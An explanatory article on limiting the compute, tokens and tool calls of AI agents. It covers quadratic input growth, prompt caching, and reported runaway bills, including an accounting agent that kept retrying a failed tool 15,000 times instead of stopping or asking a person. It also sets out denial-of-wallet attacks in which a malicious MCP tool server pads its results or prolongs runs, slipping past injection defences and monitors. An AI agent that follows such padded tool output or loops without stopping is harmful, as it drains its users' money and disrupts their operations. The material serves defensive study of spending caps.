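# Limits on the computation and tool calls of AI agents that query outside resources

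## What an agent consumes and where a limit can be placed

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, until either it or the software around it ends the loop. That software, called the host, assembles the text for each call to the model and carries out the actions. Most actions are tool calls, which are requests for outside software to do something, such as search the web, query a database or run a command. Many coding and research assistants work this way.

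Each pass through the loop consumes resources, and the loop has no built-in maximum. Anthropic warns in its documentation for the Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on its Claude models, that without limits the loop runs until the model finishes on its own. This is fine for a narrow task, but an open-ended one such as "improve this codebase" can take a long time. Developers therefore add limits, which differ a good deal in what they guarantee.

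### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows. The host first builds the context, which is all the text the model receives in one call. It consists of standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the user's request. The model reads this text as tokens, each about a short word or part of a word, and generates either a final answer or a request for a tool. If the model requests a tool, the host runs it, appends the output (the tool result) to the context, and calls the model again with the longer text. The loop ends when the model responds without requesting a tool.

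One pass through these steps is a turn. Bolin uses the word more broadly, for everything between a user's message and the final answer, which he says can include hundreds of tool calls. In Anthropic's example, a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a file. The agent runs the tests in the first turn and gets three failures. It reads two files in the second turn, edits one and reruns the tests in the third, and reports success in the fourth. The task takes four model calls but five tool calls, because one response can request several tools.

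Nobody knows in advance how many turns an agent will take. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites earlier work in which two runs of the same prompt could differ in token use by a factor of 30. Its own reruns, on bugs from real software projects, differed by a factor of only 1.34. The smaller figure looks like the ordinary spread and the larger one like an extreme, but a limit has to handle the extreme. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the problems that used the most tokens also varied the most from run to run, so averages are least reliable for the problems where they matter most.

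### What a run consumes

Providers bill for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Although input tokens are cheaper, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that they drive the cost of coding agents. It also measured about 3,500 times as many tokens in an agentic coding task as in a typical single-round reasoning task.

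An agent consumes other resources besides tokens. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes a budget with a separate entry for each resource: tokens, calls to outside interfaces, rounds of the loop, web searches, computing time in seconds, and external cost in dollars, such as the fee for a paid search. The list could also include elapsed time, the memory that the agent's tools occupy, and the load on whoever runs the resource that the agent queries.

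These quantities can vary independently. A database query that returns a single number may require the database to read millions of rows. The agent's owner pays for a handful of tokens, and the database's operator pays for the rest. Printing a long log file, by contrast, takes the computer almost no work but can add thousands of tokens to every later model call.

### Why input grows faster than the number of turns

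A tool result adds to computation mostly because the model processes it in every later call. In the simplest design, the host sends the whole history each time, so the model reads the first tool result again at the third call, the fourth and so on.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, put this into a formula. Let P be the length of the first input in tokens, T the length of each tool result, and N the number of model calls. The first call reads P tokens, the second P + T, the third P + 2T, and the last P + (N − 1)T. P appears N times in the sum, and the tool results contribute T × (0 + 1 + 2 + ... + (N − 1)), so that

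total input = N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T.

If P = 2,000 and T = 1,000, an agent reads 65,000 tokens over ten calls, 230,000 over twenty and 860,000 over forty. Each of these doublings more than triples the total, and the factor approaches four as N grows, because the second term grows with the square of N.

The formula assumes that all results have the same length, that the host keeps every one of them in full, and that the model's own output adds nothing to later inputs. The last assumption makes the total too low. If the host also keeps what the model writes, as Codex does, T should also include the length of a typical response. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes the same pattern in its token accounting for single agents, in which prompts grow linearly with the number of tool calls, the running total grows quadratically, and input makes up most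 of that total.

A host can avoid this pattern by keeping the context short. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* also tests a design that builds a fresh two-message prompt at each turn instead of replaying the history. If each of N calls reads at most W tokens, the total is at most N·W, which grows only in proportion to N. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) compares the two designs for turns of 500 tokens and a fixed context of 4,000. Resending everything uses roughly 6 times as many tokens over 100 turns and 13 times as many over 200. These values are illustrative, not measured, and they leave out whatever the agent loses by forgetting.

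Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for one call, but it stops a long run only very late. In the example above, a window of 200,000 tokens would fill up at call 199, after about 20 million tokens of input. Hosts such as Codex and Anthropic's SDK avoid even this stop through compaction, which replaces the older history with a summary when the context gets close to a threshold. Each call then uses fewer tokens, but an unlimited run no longer has a point at which it must end.

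### What prompt caching changes

Each prompt in the loop begins with the whole previous prompt, so the provider can reuse its work on that part. According to OpenAI's guide to prompt caching, the provider stores the intermediate results of reading the prompt (the "key-value states") and loads them at the next call instead of recomputing them. The provider then charges less for the repeated tokens. For Opus 5.5, writing a token to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back costs a twentieth of the normal price. The input costs for the running example at Anthropic's prices are as follows.

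| Model calls | Length of last prompt | Total input tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11,000 | 65,000 | $0.26 | $0.07 |
| 20 | 21,000 | 230,000 | $0.92 | $0.15 |
| 40 | 41,000 | 860,000 | $3.44 | $0.37 |
| 80 | 81,000 | 3,320,000 | $13.28 | $1.05 |

At 40 calls, the host pays to write 41,000 tokens and to read 819,000. The writes grow in proportion to the number of calls, and the reads still grow with its square, though at a much lower price per token. Writes and reads cost the same at 50 calls, and beyond that the reads cost more.

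Caching saves computation as well as money. Bolin describes the computation needed to run the model as linear when the cache works, which is right for the number of tokens the model must process afresh. But some work still grows with the length of the history, because each new token has to attend over the stored keys of everything before it, as OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* explains. Caching also doesn't shorten the context, and OpenAI still counts cached tokens in full towards its limits on tokens per minute.

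The discount depends on conditions that the host only partly controls. A cache entry at Anthropic lasts five minutes by default, counted from the start of the request that last used it. If a slow tool keeps the agent waiting longer than that before the fortieth call, the call costs about 20 cents instead of a little over one. Bolin notes that servers using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools that others run, can also cause an expensive cache miss by changing their tool lists mid-conversation. Measured savings are smaller than the best case in the table. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) compared long agent tasks with and without caching. With the best-performing cache setting for each model, costs were 78.5% lower for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 45.9% lower for GPT-4o.

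### Why a limit on one response does not limit a run

Most model interfaces let the caller set a maximum output length, often called `max_tokens`, and the provider cuts off any response that reaches it. This maximum applies to each call separately and covers only what the model writes, so it does not cap an agent's total spending. A tool request may be only 50 tokens long, so an agent that makes forty model calls with a maximum output of 1,000 tokens might never reach that maximum and would still read 860,000 tokens of input.

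Anthropic's *Task budgets* recommends `max_tokens` as part of "a hard cap on cost or latency", but it also explains that the setting caps each request, while an agent's loop may span many requests. A hard cap on the cost of a run therefore also needs a limit on the number of requests or on their total cost.

### Three questions to ask of any limit

A budget is the amount of a resource that someone allots to a run or part of one. Whether the run stays within its budget depends on what the limit counts, who enforces it, and whether it takes effect before deployment, before a call, or after a call.

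A step limit counts turns. In Anthropic's example of the failing tests, a limit of two steps would have stopped the agent before it edited anything. Runs under the same step limit can have very different bills. Ten calls use 65,000 tokens of input if each tool result is 1,000 tokens, and 2.27 million if each is 50,000. A token limit may not match the bill either. Anthropic's task budgets count each token once, when the model first sees or writes it, but the bill includes the history each time the host resends it. In the forty-call example, the tool results would use 39,000 tokens of such a budget, while the provider metered 860,000 tokens of input.

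The span over which a limit counts also matters. In Anthropic's SDK, the step count can restart when a user's queued message opens a new turn, but the spending total accumulates across messages until someone clears the conversation.

With an advisory budget, the host or provider tells the model how much it may use but does not enforce the limit. Anthropic's task budgets work this way. A developer might allot 64,000 tokens to a codebase review, and the model sees a running countdown but may exceed the budget, which Anthropic calls "a soft hint, not a hard cap". Ye and Tan cite research in which models often overran tight budgets set in their prompts, and conclude that prompting alone is not enough for strict enforcement.

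A cap is a limit that software enforces and the agent cannot change. The software may be the host program or the provider's. According to Docker's *Budget*, Docker's agent program stops a run that exceeds its ceiling on money, tokens or working time, but only if someone has declared a ceiling. In an example from its developer cookbook, Anthropic puts a dollar cap on a session it hosts, and the session halts with the reason "budget_reached".

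A third place for a cap is a gateway, a component that all model and tool calls must pass through. It can count calls, refuse them or cut them short. For example, a company could keep its only key to a model provider on one server, send every agent's requests through that server, and have it refuse requests once the day's spending reaches $50. This cap works for agents built on any host, as long as none has another key or route to the provider.

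Step limits are the easiest cap for developers to find. Ye and Tan compared eight agent frameworks and found that all of them had limits on iterations and time, but none had a monetary budget. Docker's program and Anthropic's SDK, which the comparison did not include, both have a monetary budget.

**When does the limit act?** Many spending caps act after a call, because its cost is known only once the response is finished. Anthropic's SDK compares spending with the cap after a response arrives, so a run can exceed the cap by the price of that response, plus whatever any subagents (agents given part of the task by the first) spend before they stop. The cost limit that Zhang and colleagues built also blocks only the calls that come after the one that exceeds it. Setting a maximum output length limits the excess. A single response from Opus 5.5 could add $2.56 in output charges with a maximum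 of 128,000 tokens, the figure in Anthropic's code examples, but only 8 cents with a maximum of 4,000.

To stay strictly under a cap, software has to act before each call, for instance by reserving the most that call could use. Hosts can also refuse a tool call before it executes, but a refusal does not end the agent's run. In Anthropic's SDK, the model receives the rejection as a tool result and typically tries a different approach, which requires at least one more model call. A host that limits tool calls therefore needs to limit model calls too.

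The earliest point at which a limit can be set is before deployment. If a developer replaces the open loop with a program that can call the model at most ten times, anyone can verify that limit by reading the program, without running it. This limits the number of calls but not their size. Limiting total input also requires a maximum length for each prompt, and limiting cost requires a maximum length for each response as well.

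## Budget overruns that nobody intended

An agent can run up a large bill without any attacker, for instance when a tool keeps failing or two agents keep replying to each other. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 such overruns that users reported between 2023 and 2026 in 21 agent frameworks and related projects, which developers use to build hosts. The most severe of these cost one user about $2,150. Press reports and blog posts describe two far larger losses, of about $50,000 and $47,000, but the evidence for them is weaker.

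### How Khan collected the reports

Khan studied agent projects on GitHub, where software projects publish their code and keep public lists of reported problems, called issues. He selected projects that at least 1,000 users had starred and that either offered a budget, cost or token setting or had an issue whose title mentioned runaway spending. He then searched their issues for terms such as "infinite loop", "runaway" and "max_turns". A broad search in summer 2025 returned about 950 candidates. A language model filtered these for relevance to cost and a person then coded them, leaving 76. A narrower manual search that autumn added 33 more.

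An issue qualified if it included a dollar loss or a multiplied token count, if it described a specific way the failure happened, or if a project maintainer acknowledged the wider problem. The final catalogue has 110 entries.

Khan counts 63 of these as confirmed production failures, meaning that a user publicly reported reproducible symptoms of a cost overrun. Khan quotes each report and gives the cost if the user stated one. The definition doesn't require an invoice or a provider's log.

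The other 47 entries are supplementary, since they are evidence of missing caps rather than of overspending. In 28 of them, a maintainer acknowledges that the framework's budget feature is missing or broken. In 14, a user asks for such a feature without reporting an overrun. The last five combine a request with a partial report of an overrun.

### What the catalogue can support

A second coder, Zahid Hussain, labelled the entries without seeing the first set of labels. Each entry could be a bug that the project had fixed, an unfixed bug, a statement by a maintainer, or a feature request. The two sets of labels matched in 101 of 113 comparisons, or 89.4%. (There are three more comparisons than entries because Khan kept some early ratings of entries that he later renumbered.)

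Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and c the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c).

Chance alone would produce agreement of about 35%, given how often each label occurs. Khan reports a high kappa of 0.837 (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.919).

This figure does not validate the count of 63, however. The coders labelled 82 of the 110 entries as fixed or unfixed bugs, but Khan counts only 63 as confirmed. He calls the split between confirmed and supplementary entries an editorial grouping, and it does not match any single column of his data. He also considers the distinction between an unfixed bug and a feature request the weakest in the scheme, because an issue titled "Can we control X?" could be either. He therefore bases his main claims on all 110 entries.

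The catalogue also can't be used to estimate how common overruns are, since Khan chose projects partly because they had cost failures. He left out small projects, projects not in English, and closed products such as Cursor and Replit Agent. The number of entries rose from 25 in 2024 to 52 in 2025, but the number of agent projects was growing too, and Khan doesn't read the increase as a trend.

Khan's first sample shows that the same kind of failure recurs in projects that different teams built independently. To check whether his search terms had produced this pattern, he also took 20 popular agent projects without filtering for cost problems. He read 186 of their issues and found 63 that qualified, coincidentally the same number as in the first sample, spread over 12 of the projects. This second sample is weaker evidence because only one person coded it, and for most of the 63 he had read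 only the title and first comment.

Khan also found no overrun that anyone prevented before a user had paid for it. This is expected in a collection of bug reports, because people rarely report an overrun that a cap prevented. Several projects fixed the fault within a day or two of the report, which is more informative because it indicates that the maintainers could fix these bugs once they knew of them.

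### Eight kinds of failure

Khan sorted all 110 entries by what drove up the cost.

| Kind of failure | Entries | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Costs that the operator cannot see properly | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 |
| Storage amplification | 13 | 5 |
| No budget feature | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 | 6 |
| Provider settings dropped without warning | 6 | 3 |
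| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

In a retry loop, the agent or its host repeats an action that keeps failing. Each attempt may cost only a few cents, and nothing tracks the total. The host's own maintenance tasks can also loop. In one reported fault, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, kept compacting the session's history. A model writes the summary for each compaction, so every compaction is another paid model call, and one user spent $235 in four days. A patch followed within two days of the report, but a later report of the same pattern refers to at least ten others from August to December 2025.

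Growing context can produce a large bill in a single step. In Mastra, another agent framework, a second model observes the agent's run. During runs with many tool calls, one call to this observer could reach 2 million tokens. At the price of Claude Opus 5.5 given earlier, the input for that call would cost $8, even though the call does none of the user's work. According to another Mastra entry, a token limiter did not act on each turn of the loop. Maintainers sometimes let the context grow on purpose. A maintainer of smolagents, Hugging Face's agent library, said the project had decided not to shorten the record of earlier steps because "that would introduce silent errors".

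Images can overflow the context when software puts them into the prompt as text. The usual encoding, base64, turns a one-megabyte image into about 1.3 million characters, which the model processes as tokens. In one entry, a single image exceeded the context limit by a factor of 31.

Poor visibility of costs makes spending limits less reliable, because most of them depend on usage figures from the provider. Khan points to reports from Pydantic AI, another framework, in which those figures were incomplete. A limit based on total reported usage would undercount the cost of those calls. Limits can also fail when a framework accepts a maximum output length from the developer but never passes it on, because the provider then has no maximum to enforce.

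Where a framework has no budget feature, developers tend to use a step limit instead. When work is delegated, two agents can both check the same remaining budget before either has recorded what it has used, and then both go ahead. Khan's paper also presents a library in the programming language Rust meant to prevent this mistake.

The categories overlap, and the coders agreed on them much less than on the labels. Kappa for the kind of failure was only 0.44, with a confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.55. The coders reliably identified only two kinds, poor cost visibility (0.78) and media (0.65). The categories are hard to separate because a retry loop, for example, usually lengthens the context too and would have ended sooner if the framework had had a budget. Khan describes one LangChain entry as a retry loop in one place and cites it under missing budgets in another. The table is therefore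 a useful list of failures, but it can't establish that retry loops are twice as common as growing context.

### The accounting agent

Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case study from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google Cloud's security consultancy, Mandiant. An accounting agent entered a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to outside services in less than an hour. It ran up the $50,000 bill and disrupted live business transactions.

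Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells the same case and explains what triggered it. A financial company had assigned the agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger, with permission to read and change its billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted null, a field that should have been empty, and called a formatting tool to deal with the record, but the tool failed. Instead of stopping or asking a person, the agent kept trying to correct the record, and each attempt led to more paid calls. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither names the company.

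The figures don't show what the money was spent on. They imply about $3.30 per call and four calls a second. At Opus 5.5's input price, $3.30 buys more than 800,000 tokens, and a single loop that waits for each answer could hardly send calls that large so quickly. Perhaps many calls ran in parallel, or perhaps much of the bill came from cloud services other than a language model. A cap on model tokens would have stopped the run if the calls were parallel, but could have missed most of the cost if it came from other services.

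### The $47,000 conversation

Ye and Tan open their paper with a four-agent research system in which two agents were stuck in a loop of clarification requests for eleven days. The team learned of the loop from a $47,000 invoice. Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* lists the agents' roles as research, analysis, verification and summary. One agent produced an analysis, another asked for more, and the first complied. Each reply contained new material to ask about, so the exchange continued. If the whole sum was spent in those eleven days, the loop cost about $178 an hour.

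Ye and Tan rely on a November 2025 article on the website Tech Startups. Anhaia traces the story further back, to a Medium post. *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, by Data Party THU, is a first-person version. According to ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), the company was GetOnStack, which is now developing a platform for deploying such systems. The story thus seems to come from one company's account of its own failure, and that company has a commercial interest in people's concern about such failures.

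The versions also differ. In the first-person account, the weekly bill rose from $127 in the first week to $18,400 in the fourth. One retelling gives $891 and $6,240 for the weeks between, which brings the total to $25,658, more than $21,000 short of the reported $47,000. Ye and Tan write that the team had no real-time cost monitoring, but the newsletter of TinyFish, a software vendor, reports that the team had monitoring and lacked a way to stop the agents through software. The loop is plausible, since each agent was only doing its assigned task, but the $47,000 is best treated as the company's claim.

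### Why alerts and rate limits miss a slow loop

Ordinary monitoring would not have caught that conversation. Hall, in *How to stop an AI agent from burning $47,000 in a loop*, says that every health check passed throughout the eleven days. CNCF (2026), a foundation for open-source cloud software, explains that standard monitoring checks whether a service is running, how fast it responds and whether it returns errors. An agent in a loop can pass all of these checks because its requests succeed and its answers arrive on time. The only sign of trouble is that its requests closely resemble earlier ones.

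A rate limit restricts the number of calls or tokens per minute, so it doesn't stop a slow loop. Suppose an agent retries a failing query once a minute at 5 cents per attempt. That comes to $72 a day, or $2,160 over thirty days. A limit of 60 calls a minute has no effect, because the agent uses only a sixtieth of it. A limit low enough to slow the loop would also make normal work impractical, since even the four model calls needed to fix the failing tests in the earlier example would take more than four minutes.

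A billing alert does track accumulated cost, but usually for a whole account and against a threshold set above normal use. If the company in this example normally spends $10,000 a month on its agents, the loop raises its daily bill by about a fifth. That is easy to mistake for a busy week, especially when the cost of a task varies so much from run to run. An alert set at $15,000 a month would never go off. Even an alert that goes off may not identify the agent responsible, and the loop continues until someone reads the message and finds a way to stop it.

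Fast loops are a different problem because they can spend a lot before anyone responds. The accounting agent spent roughly $830 a minute, so a person who took ten minutes to respond to an alert would have lost a further $8,300, even if the billing data had arrived without delay. Churchill also argues that a run like this is over by the time an alert fires. A rate limit would have helped only by slowing the loss. At 60 calls a minute and the same average price per call, the agent could still have spent about $12,000 in an hour.

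Khan compared several kinds of limit by reproducing a retry loop from the catalogue under a cap of about half a cent. Frameworks that only counted steps overshot by up to 1,395% of the cap, because step counts don't reflect the length of responses. Tools that added up the cost after each response allowed one call too many before stopping the run. A single call can cost a large percentage of so small a cap, so these figures are a poor guide to the size of the overshoot on bigger budgets, but the two kinds of limit would still differ.

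A cap on the total cost of each task limits both slow and fast overruns. With a cap of $20, the slow loop would end after 400 attempts, in less than seven hours, and the accounting agent would stop after six or seven calls. The cap has to cover every paid service the agent can reach, and restarting a task must not reset the amount it has already spent.

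## Tool servers that run up an agent's bill

Nobody meant the accounting agent to spend $50,000, but an attacker can cause an overrun on purpose. A denial-of-wallet attack makes the victim pay for needless computation. Kelly and colleagues formalised the idea in 2021 for serverless computing, where a cloud provider runs a customer's code on request and bills for each run, so a flood of requests produces a large bill. With agents, the attacker doesn't need to send any requests. Zhang and colleagues study an attacker who controls a tool the agent already uses.

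### An approved tool with an inflated answer

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a software package fails, and the agent consults a remote diagnostic service over MCP that the developer approved earlier. The service's operator, or someone who has broken into it, returns a plausible diagnosis padded with extra text and recommends a further check. The host adds the answer to the context, so every later call to the model includes the padding, and the developer pays for it each time. The recommendation also gives the agent a reason to call the service again, which brings in more padding.

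The attacker only needs to control what the tool returns, and doesn't need passwords, access to the victim's files, or influence over the model or its provider. The money goes to the model provider, so the attacker would be after harm rather than direct profit. If the host has no spending cap, the bill keeps growing, but even with a cap, the padding can use up the budget before the agent finishes the task.

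Common security checks don't address this attack. MCP recommends that hosts check structured results against the tool's declared format, but a correctly formatted result can still be expensive. Defences against prompt injection, in which outside text redirects an agent to a different task, look for that change, but in this attack the agent keeps working on the user's task.

Zhang and colleagues identify three ways a tool can raise the cost. It can add text that the host keeps, get the model to write more, or prolong the run. These effects can combine, as the earlier example shows. Its input cost $0.26 over ten calls, with 1,000 tokens per tool result, at Claude Opus 5.5's uncached price.

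- If each result is twice as long, the input costs $0.44.
- If the model also writes 1,000 tokens per call and the host keeps them, the original run costs $0.64, because output is more expensive and the model later rereads it as input.
- If the original run takes twice as many calls, it costs $0.92.
- All three changes together bring it to $2.84, about eleven times the original cost.

The researchers tested six variants of the attack, which differ in their main mechanism and in whether the returned text changes during the session.

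### Why 14,293 times the input cost only a few dollars

Zhang and colleagues built DoW-Bench to measure the damage. This test harness connects an agent to a malicious tool, sends a short request and records the tokens in every call. The main results cover 243 sessions, with and without an attack, on six model families (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3, Nemotron and Qwen 3). One session on Mistral Large consumed 14,293 times the input of its first call. Yet no session cost more than $3.40 at listed prices. The most expensive session without an attack cost $0.025.

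The amplification factor in DoW-Bench is large mainly because its divisor is small. The factor is the total input of a session divided by the input of its first call, and the sessions began with a request of only 2 to 10 tokens. The forty-call version of the running example has no attacker, but its factor is 430 because it reads 860,000 tokens in total and its first input is 2,000. Cutting that first input to 60 tokens would make the run cheaper, with a total of 782,400 tokens, but would raise the factor to 13,040.

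Harmless sessions in DoW-Bench therefore have high factors too. Their median is between 24 and 55 for five of the six families, and 1 for Qwen 3, because its typical harmless session ended after a single call. One harmless GPT-4o session reached 209. Comparing attacked sessions with harmless ones on the same model is more informative. On Mistral Large, the simplest attack had a median factor of 4,337, about 183 times the harmless median. The attack's median was only three times the harmless median on GPT-4o-mini, and slightly below it on Llama 3.3.

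The dollar figures are easier to interpret, but they come from fewer sessions. Another 13 sessions bring the total to 256, of which 78 used a model with a listed price above zero. Of those 78, 69 were attacks and nine were harmless. The attacks cost $0.82 on average and the harmless sessions $0.014. At those averages, a company whose agents ran a thousand sessions a day would pay about $820 if every session were attacked, instead of $14. The three most expensive variants all rely on kept input, but the variants that rely on output or on extra turns across several tools had only three priced sessions each.

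Such an attack could also cost more than the $3.40. Zhang and colleagues capped turns and spending in their live experiments, and the records of the main runs don't include the turn limits. Several of the models date from 2024, and a more capable model isn't necessarily safer. Under the simplest attack, GPT-4o had a median factor of 5,778, compared with 107 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

The length of a run seems to matter most. Across combinations of model family and attack, the average factor had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of turns. On Llama 3.3, all nine sessions under the simplest attack ended within two turns, while an attack that began with small results reached an average factor of 386. In a separate test on two providers, Groq and Mistral, Zhang and colleagues fixed both the attacks and the harmless work at four turns and four tool calls. The simplest attack cost 25% more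 than harmless work on Groq and 31% more on Mistral. An attack that started small cost 12% less than harmless work on Groq and about the same on Mistral. Each comparison rests on five sessions, but they suggest that padding adds little to the bill unless the run is long. Caching halved the total cost on Mistral and reduced it by 1% on Groq, but attacks still cost roughly as much as harmless work.

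A host also could not rely on the model to end the run. In one variant of the attack on Llama 3.3, the typical session ended after one call (a median factor of 1), but the worst of the eleven sessions reached a factor of 2,437.

### Other attacks use other baselines

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that an attack made a model write 658 times as many tokens as it wrote for the same tasks with a benign tool. This factor isn't directly comparable with 14,293, which measures something else. On one set of test queries, Mistral Large wrote an average of 57,255 output tokens per query under attack and 87 without it. At the Opus 5.5 output price, that is $1.15 per query instead of a fifth of a cent.

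The malicious server makes the agent send a series of long tool requests and returns the real result only at the end. A maximum output length doesn't prevent this, because the attack can reach the limit again at every turn. Here too, the ratio of output with the attack to output without it depends heavily on the baseline. Seed-32B had the longest average output, 90,298 tokens, but that is only 95 times its baseline, because it already writes 950 tokens on the same queries without an attack.

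The user may not notice anything, because the agent often still gives the right answer. With Llama 3.3 on one benchmark, the agent went through the intended long exchange and still completed the task in 96.2% of attacked queries, compared with a normal success rate of 98.1%. The gap was often wider for the other models, up to 19 percentage points, though some of it may come from runs in which the agent solved the task without falling for the attack. Automated monitors for unsafe or suspicious behaviour flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks.

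Zhou and colleagues ran the models on their own hardware, so they could also measure energy use, which rose by a factor of roughly 100 to 560, and the speed of other work on the same machines, which fell by about half. The tests used a simulated agent with prepared tool results and tasks that normally need a single tool, so the ratios could be quite different for agents whose tasks are already long.

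Zhang and colleagues also summarise Lee, Jang and colleagues' *Overthinking Loops in Agents* (2026), in which MCP tools send an agent from one to another in a loop and increase token use by up to 142 times. The summary doesn't give the baseline, so the figure can't be compared with the others. Two other papers report much smaller increases. According to Zhang and colleagues, Dong, Feng and Wang's *Clawdrain* (2026) found that a realistic deployment of the agent OpenClaw used six to seven times the tokens when it ran a tampered skill (a package of instructions that an agent loads). *OTora* reports up to ten times the reasoning tokens, the text a model writes to itself before it acts, for agents that shop, handle email or operate a computer. Increases of this size may be closer to what an attacker could achieve against an agent that already does substantial work, because its baseline is higher.

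Luo, Dai and colleagues, in *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (2026), looked for flaws instead of measuring how far one attack could go. Their fuzzing tool, AgentDoS, automatically generates many inputs and directs them towards parts of an agent's code that seem open to excessive resource use. According to Zhang and colleagues, it found 36 vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 open-source agents. This suggests that missing limits are common in agent code, although a count of flaws doesn't show how much each would cost a victim. The paper's public materials include the 20 agents, but only researchers who pass a review can obtain AgentDoS.

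### Keeping, dropping or compressing old results

The attack depends on the host keeping what the tool returned, so the host could delete it. Zhang and colleagues tested three policies in 144 planned sessions, split between Groq and Mistral. Under the first, the host kept every tool result in full. Under the second, it kept the latest result and replaced earlier ones with short markers that recorded only where they came from. Under the third, it replaced earlier results with a brief summary of their facts. Ordinary code wrote these summaries, so they required no extra model call, unlike the compaction described earlier.

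Half of the sessions were used to measure cost. In these, each tool result repeated the facts needed for the task and added useless text, so the host could discard old results without losing any of those facts. Keeping every result cost 35.9% more than dropping old ones on Mistral and 22.3% more on Groq. Compared with compressing results, it cost 30.0% more on Mistral and 21.2% more on Groq.

In the other half, each result contained a different record that the agent needed later. When the host dropped old results, the agent solved only 2 of 12 tasks with each provider. With compression, it solved 10 of 12 on Mistral and 11 of 12 on Groq, about as many as when the host kept everything. A host that deletes history indiscriminately may therefore save money but cause tasks to fail.

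These percentages are far smaller than a factor of 14,293, and the typical difference in cost was about a hundredth of a cent per session. They measure only the effect of keeping old text in a short session with an inexpensive model. They would be larger in a long session, where repeated input grows with the square of the number of calls.

Compression also depends on recognising which facts matter. Zhang and colleagues designed the tasks and knew what kind of record each result would contain. A general-purpose host receives web pages, logs and source code, and it would be much harder to write a rule for these that keeps the one line the agent will need ten turns later. Compression doesn't limit the number of calls or how much the model writes, so Zhang and colleagues combine it with caps.

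### Four limits in the host

They proposed four limits, D1 to D4, which the host checks before it sends anything back to the model. They tested each at three levels of strictness.

| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1: input tokens per session / per turn | 20,000 / 8,000 | 50,000 / 20,000 | 200,000 / 100,000 |
| D2: growth between calls, in tokens / as a multiple of the first input | 5,000 / 2 | 10,000 / 3 | 50,000 / 10 |
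| D3: tool turns in a row / tool calls per turn / tool calls in total | 3 / 2 / 10 | 5 / 3 / 15 | 10 / 5 / 30 |
| D4: cost of the session | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

D1 caps the size of the input. In the running example, the prompt reaches 21,000 tokens at the twentieth call, which is over the moderate limit for one turn. The same cap applies whether the text came from a malicious tool or from a user who pasted in a book.

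D2 measures how much the input grows from one call to the next. It stops the run if the input grows by more than a fixed amount, or if the growth is both above 2,000 tokens and large relative to the first input. At the moderate level, an input that starts at 2,000 tokens can grow by up to 6,000 tokens per call, so the running example would pass, but one that starts at 60 tokens can grow by only 2,000. D2 is therefore particularly sensitive in a benchmark whose sessions start with a few words. An agent that reads one long source file could also trigger it.

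D3 sets separate caps on the number of tool calls in one turn, in an unbroken series of turns and in the whole session. Without these caps, an agent could stay under a step limit by making many calls in each turn, or keep making small calls for hours.

D4 adds up the cost of input and output and stops the run once the total passes the cap. It is the only one of the four that accounts for the higher price of output. Like other caps that act after a call, it can overshoot. In one constructed test with D2 switched off, D4 stopped the run at $0.127, above the moderate cap of $0.10.

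Zhang and colleagues tested the limits by replaying recordings of 41 attacks at all three levels, and the limits stopped all 123 replays. D2 was the first to act in 40 of the 41 attacks. In tests on one sample of each variant, removing D2 delayed the stop by two to four turns for all variants but one, and the cost before the stop rose by a factor of 4 to 15. The cost still stayed at about 15 cents or less because another limit stopped the attack.

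A recording can't react to a limit as a real attacker can, so the researchers also constructed seven sequences with full knowledge of the moderate thresholds. The most expensive cost $0.105 before the host stopped it. In 25 live attack sessions, the limits stopped 23, and the provider's own cap on request size stopped the other two. These results are convincing evidence that the limits bound the loss, since every attack must eventually use more input, calls or money. But a stopped run leaves the user without an answer, so the attacker can still keep the work from getting done.

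### What the limits do to ordinary work

At the moderate level, D2 stopped only 2 of 1,050 harmless runs, but the runs averaged about three turns. In another test, which used 60 longer workflows that each needed 8 to 12 steps, the moderate D3 interrupted every one at the sixth turn.

Zhang and colleagues then changed D3 so that it restricts long series of turns only when the kept history is also growing abnormally. The new D3 interrupted none of the 60 workflows, though the researchers had used the same workflows to design it, and D4 still stopped seven of them for cost. The full set of limits still stopped all 41 recorded attacks.

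A much simpler rule, a single ceiling of 20,000 input tokens, stopped all six sample attacks and none of the 1,050 harmless runs. It acted later than a slightly adjusted D2, after an average of 4.7 turns instead of 2.3, and let through 26% of the attack's cost instead of 5%. The growth test may not be worth the trouble for a developer who can tolerate losing a few cents per session.

### Spending that depends on progress

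Any fixed cap low enough to limit an attack may also stop a legitimate task shortly before the end. Zhang and colleagues try to avoid this by raising the cap, D4, as the agent makes progress. The host sets it at $0.10 to start, then raises it to $0.13 when the agent has reached seven of ten milestones and to $0.16 when the agent has reached all ten and only has to finish its answer.

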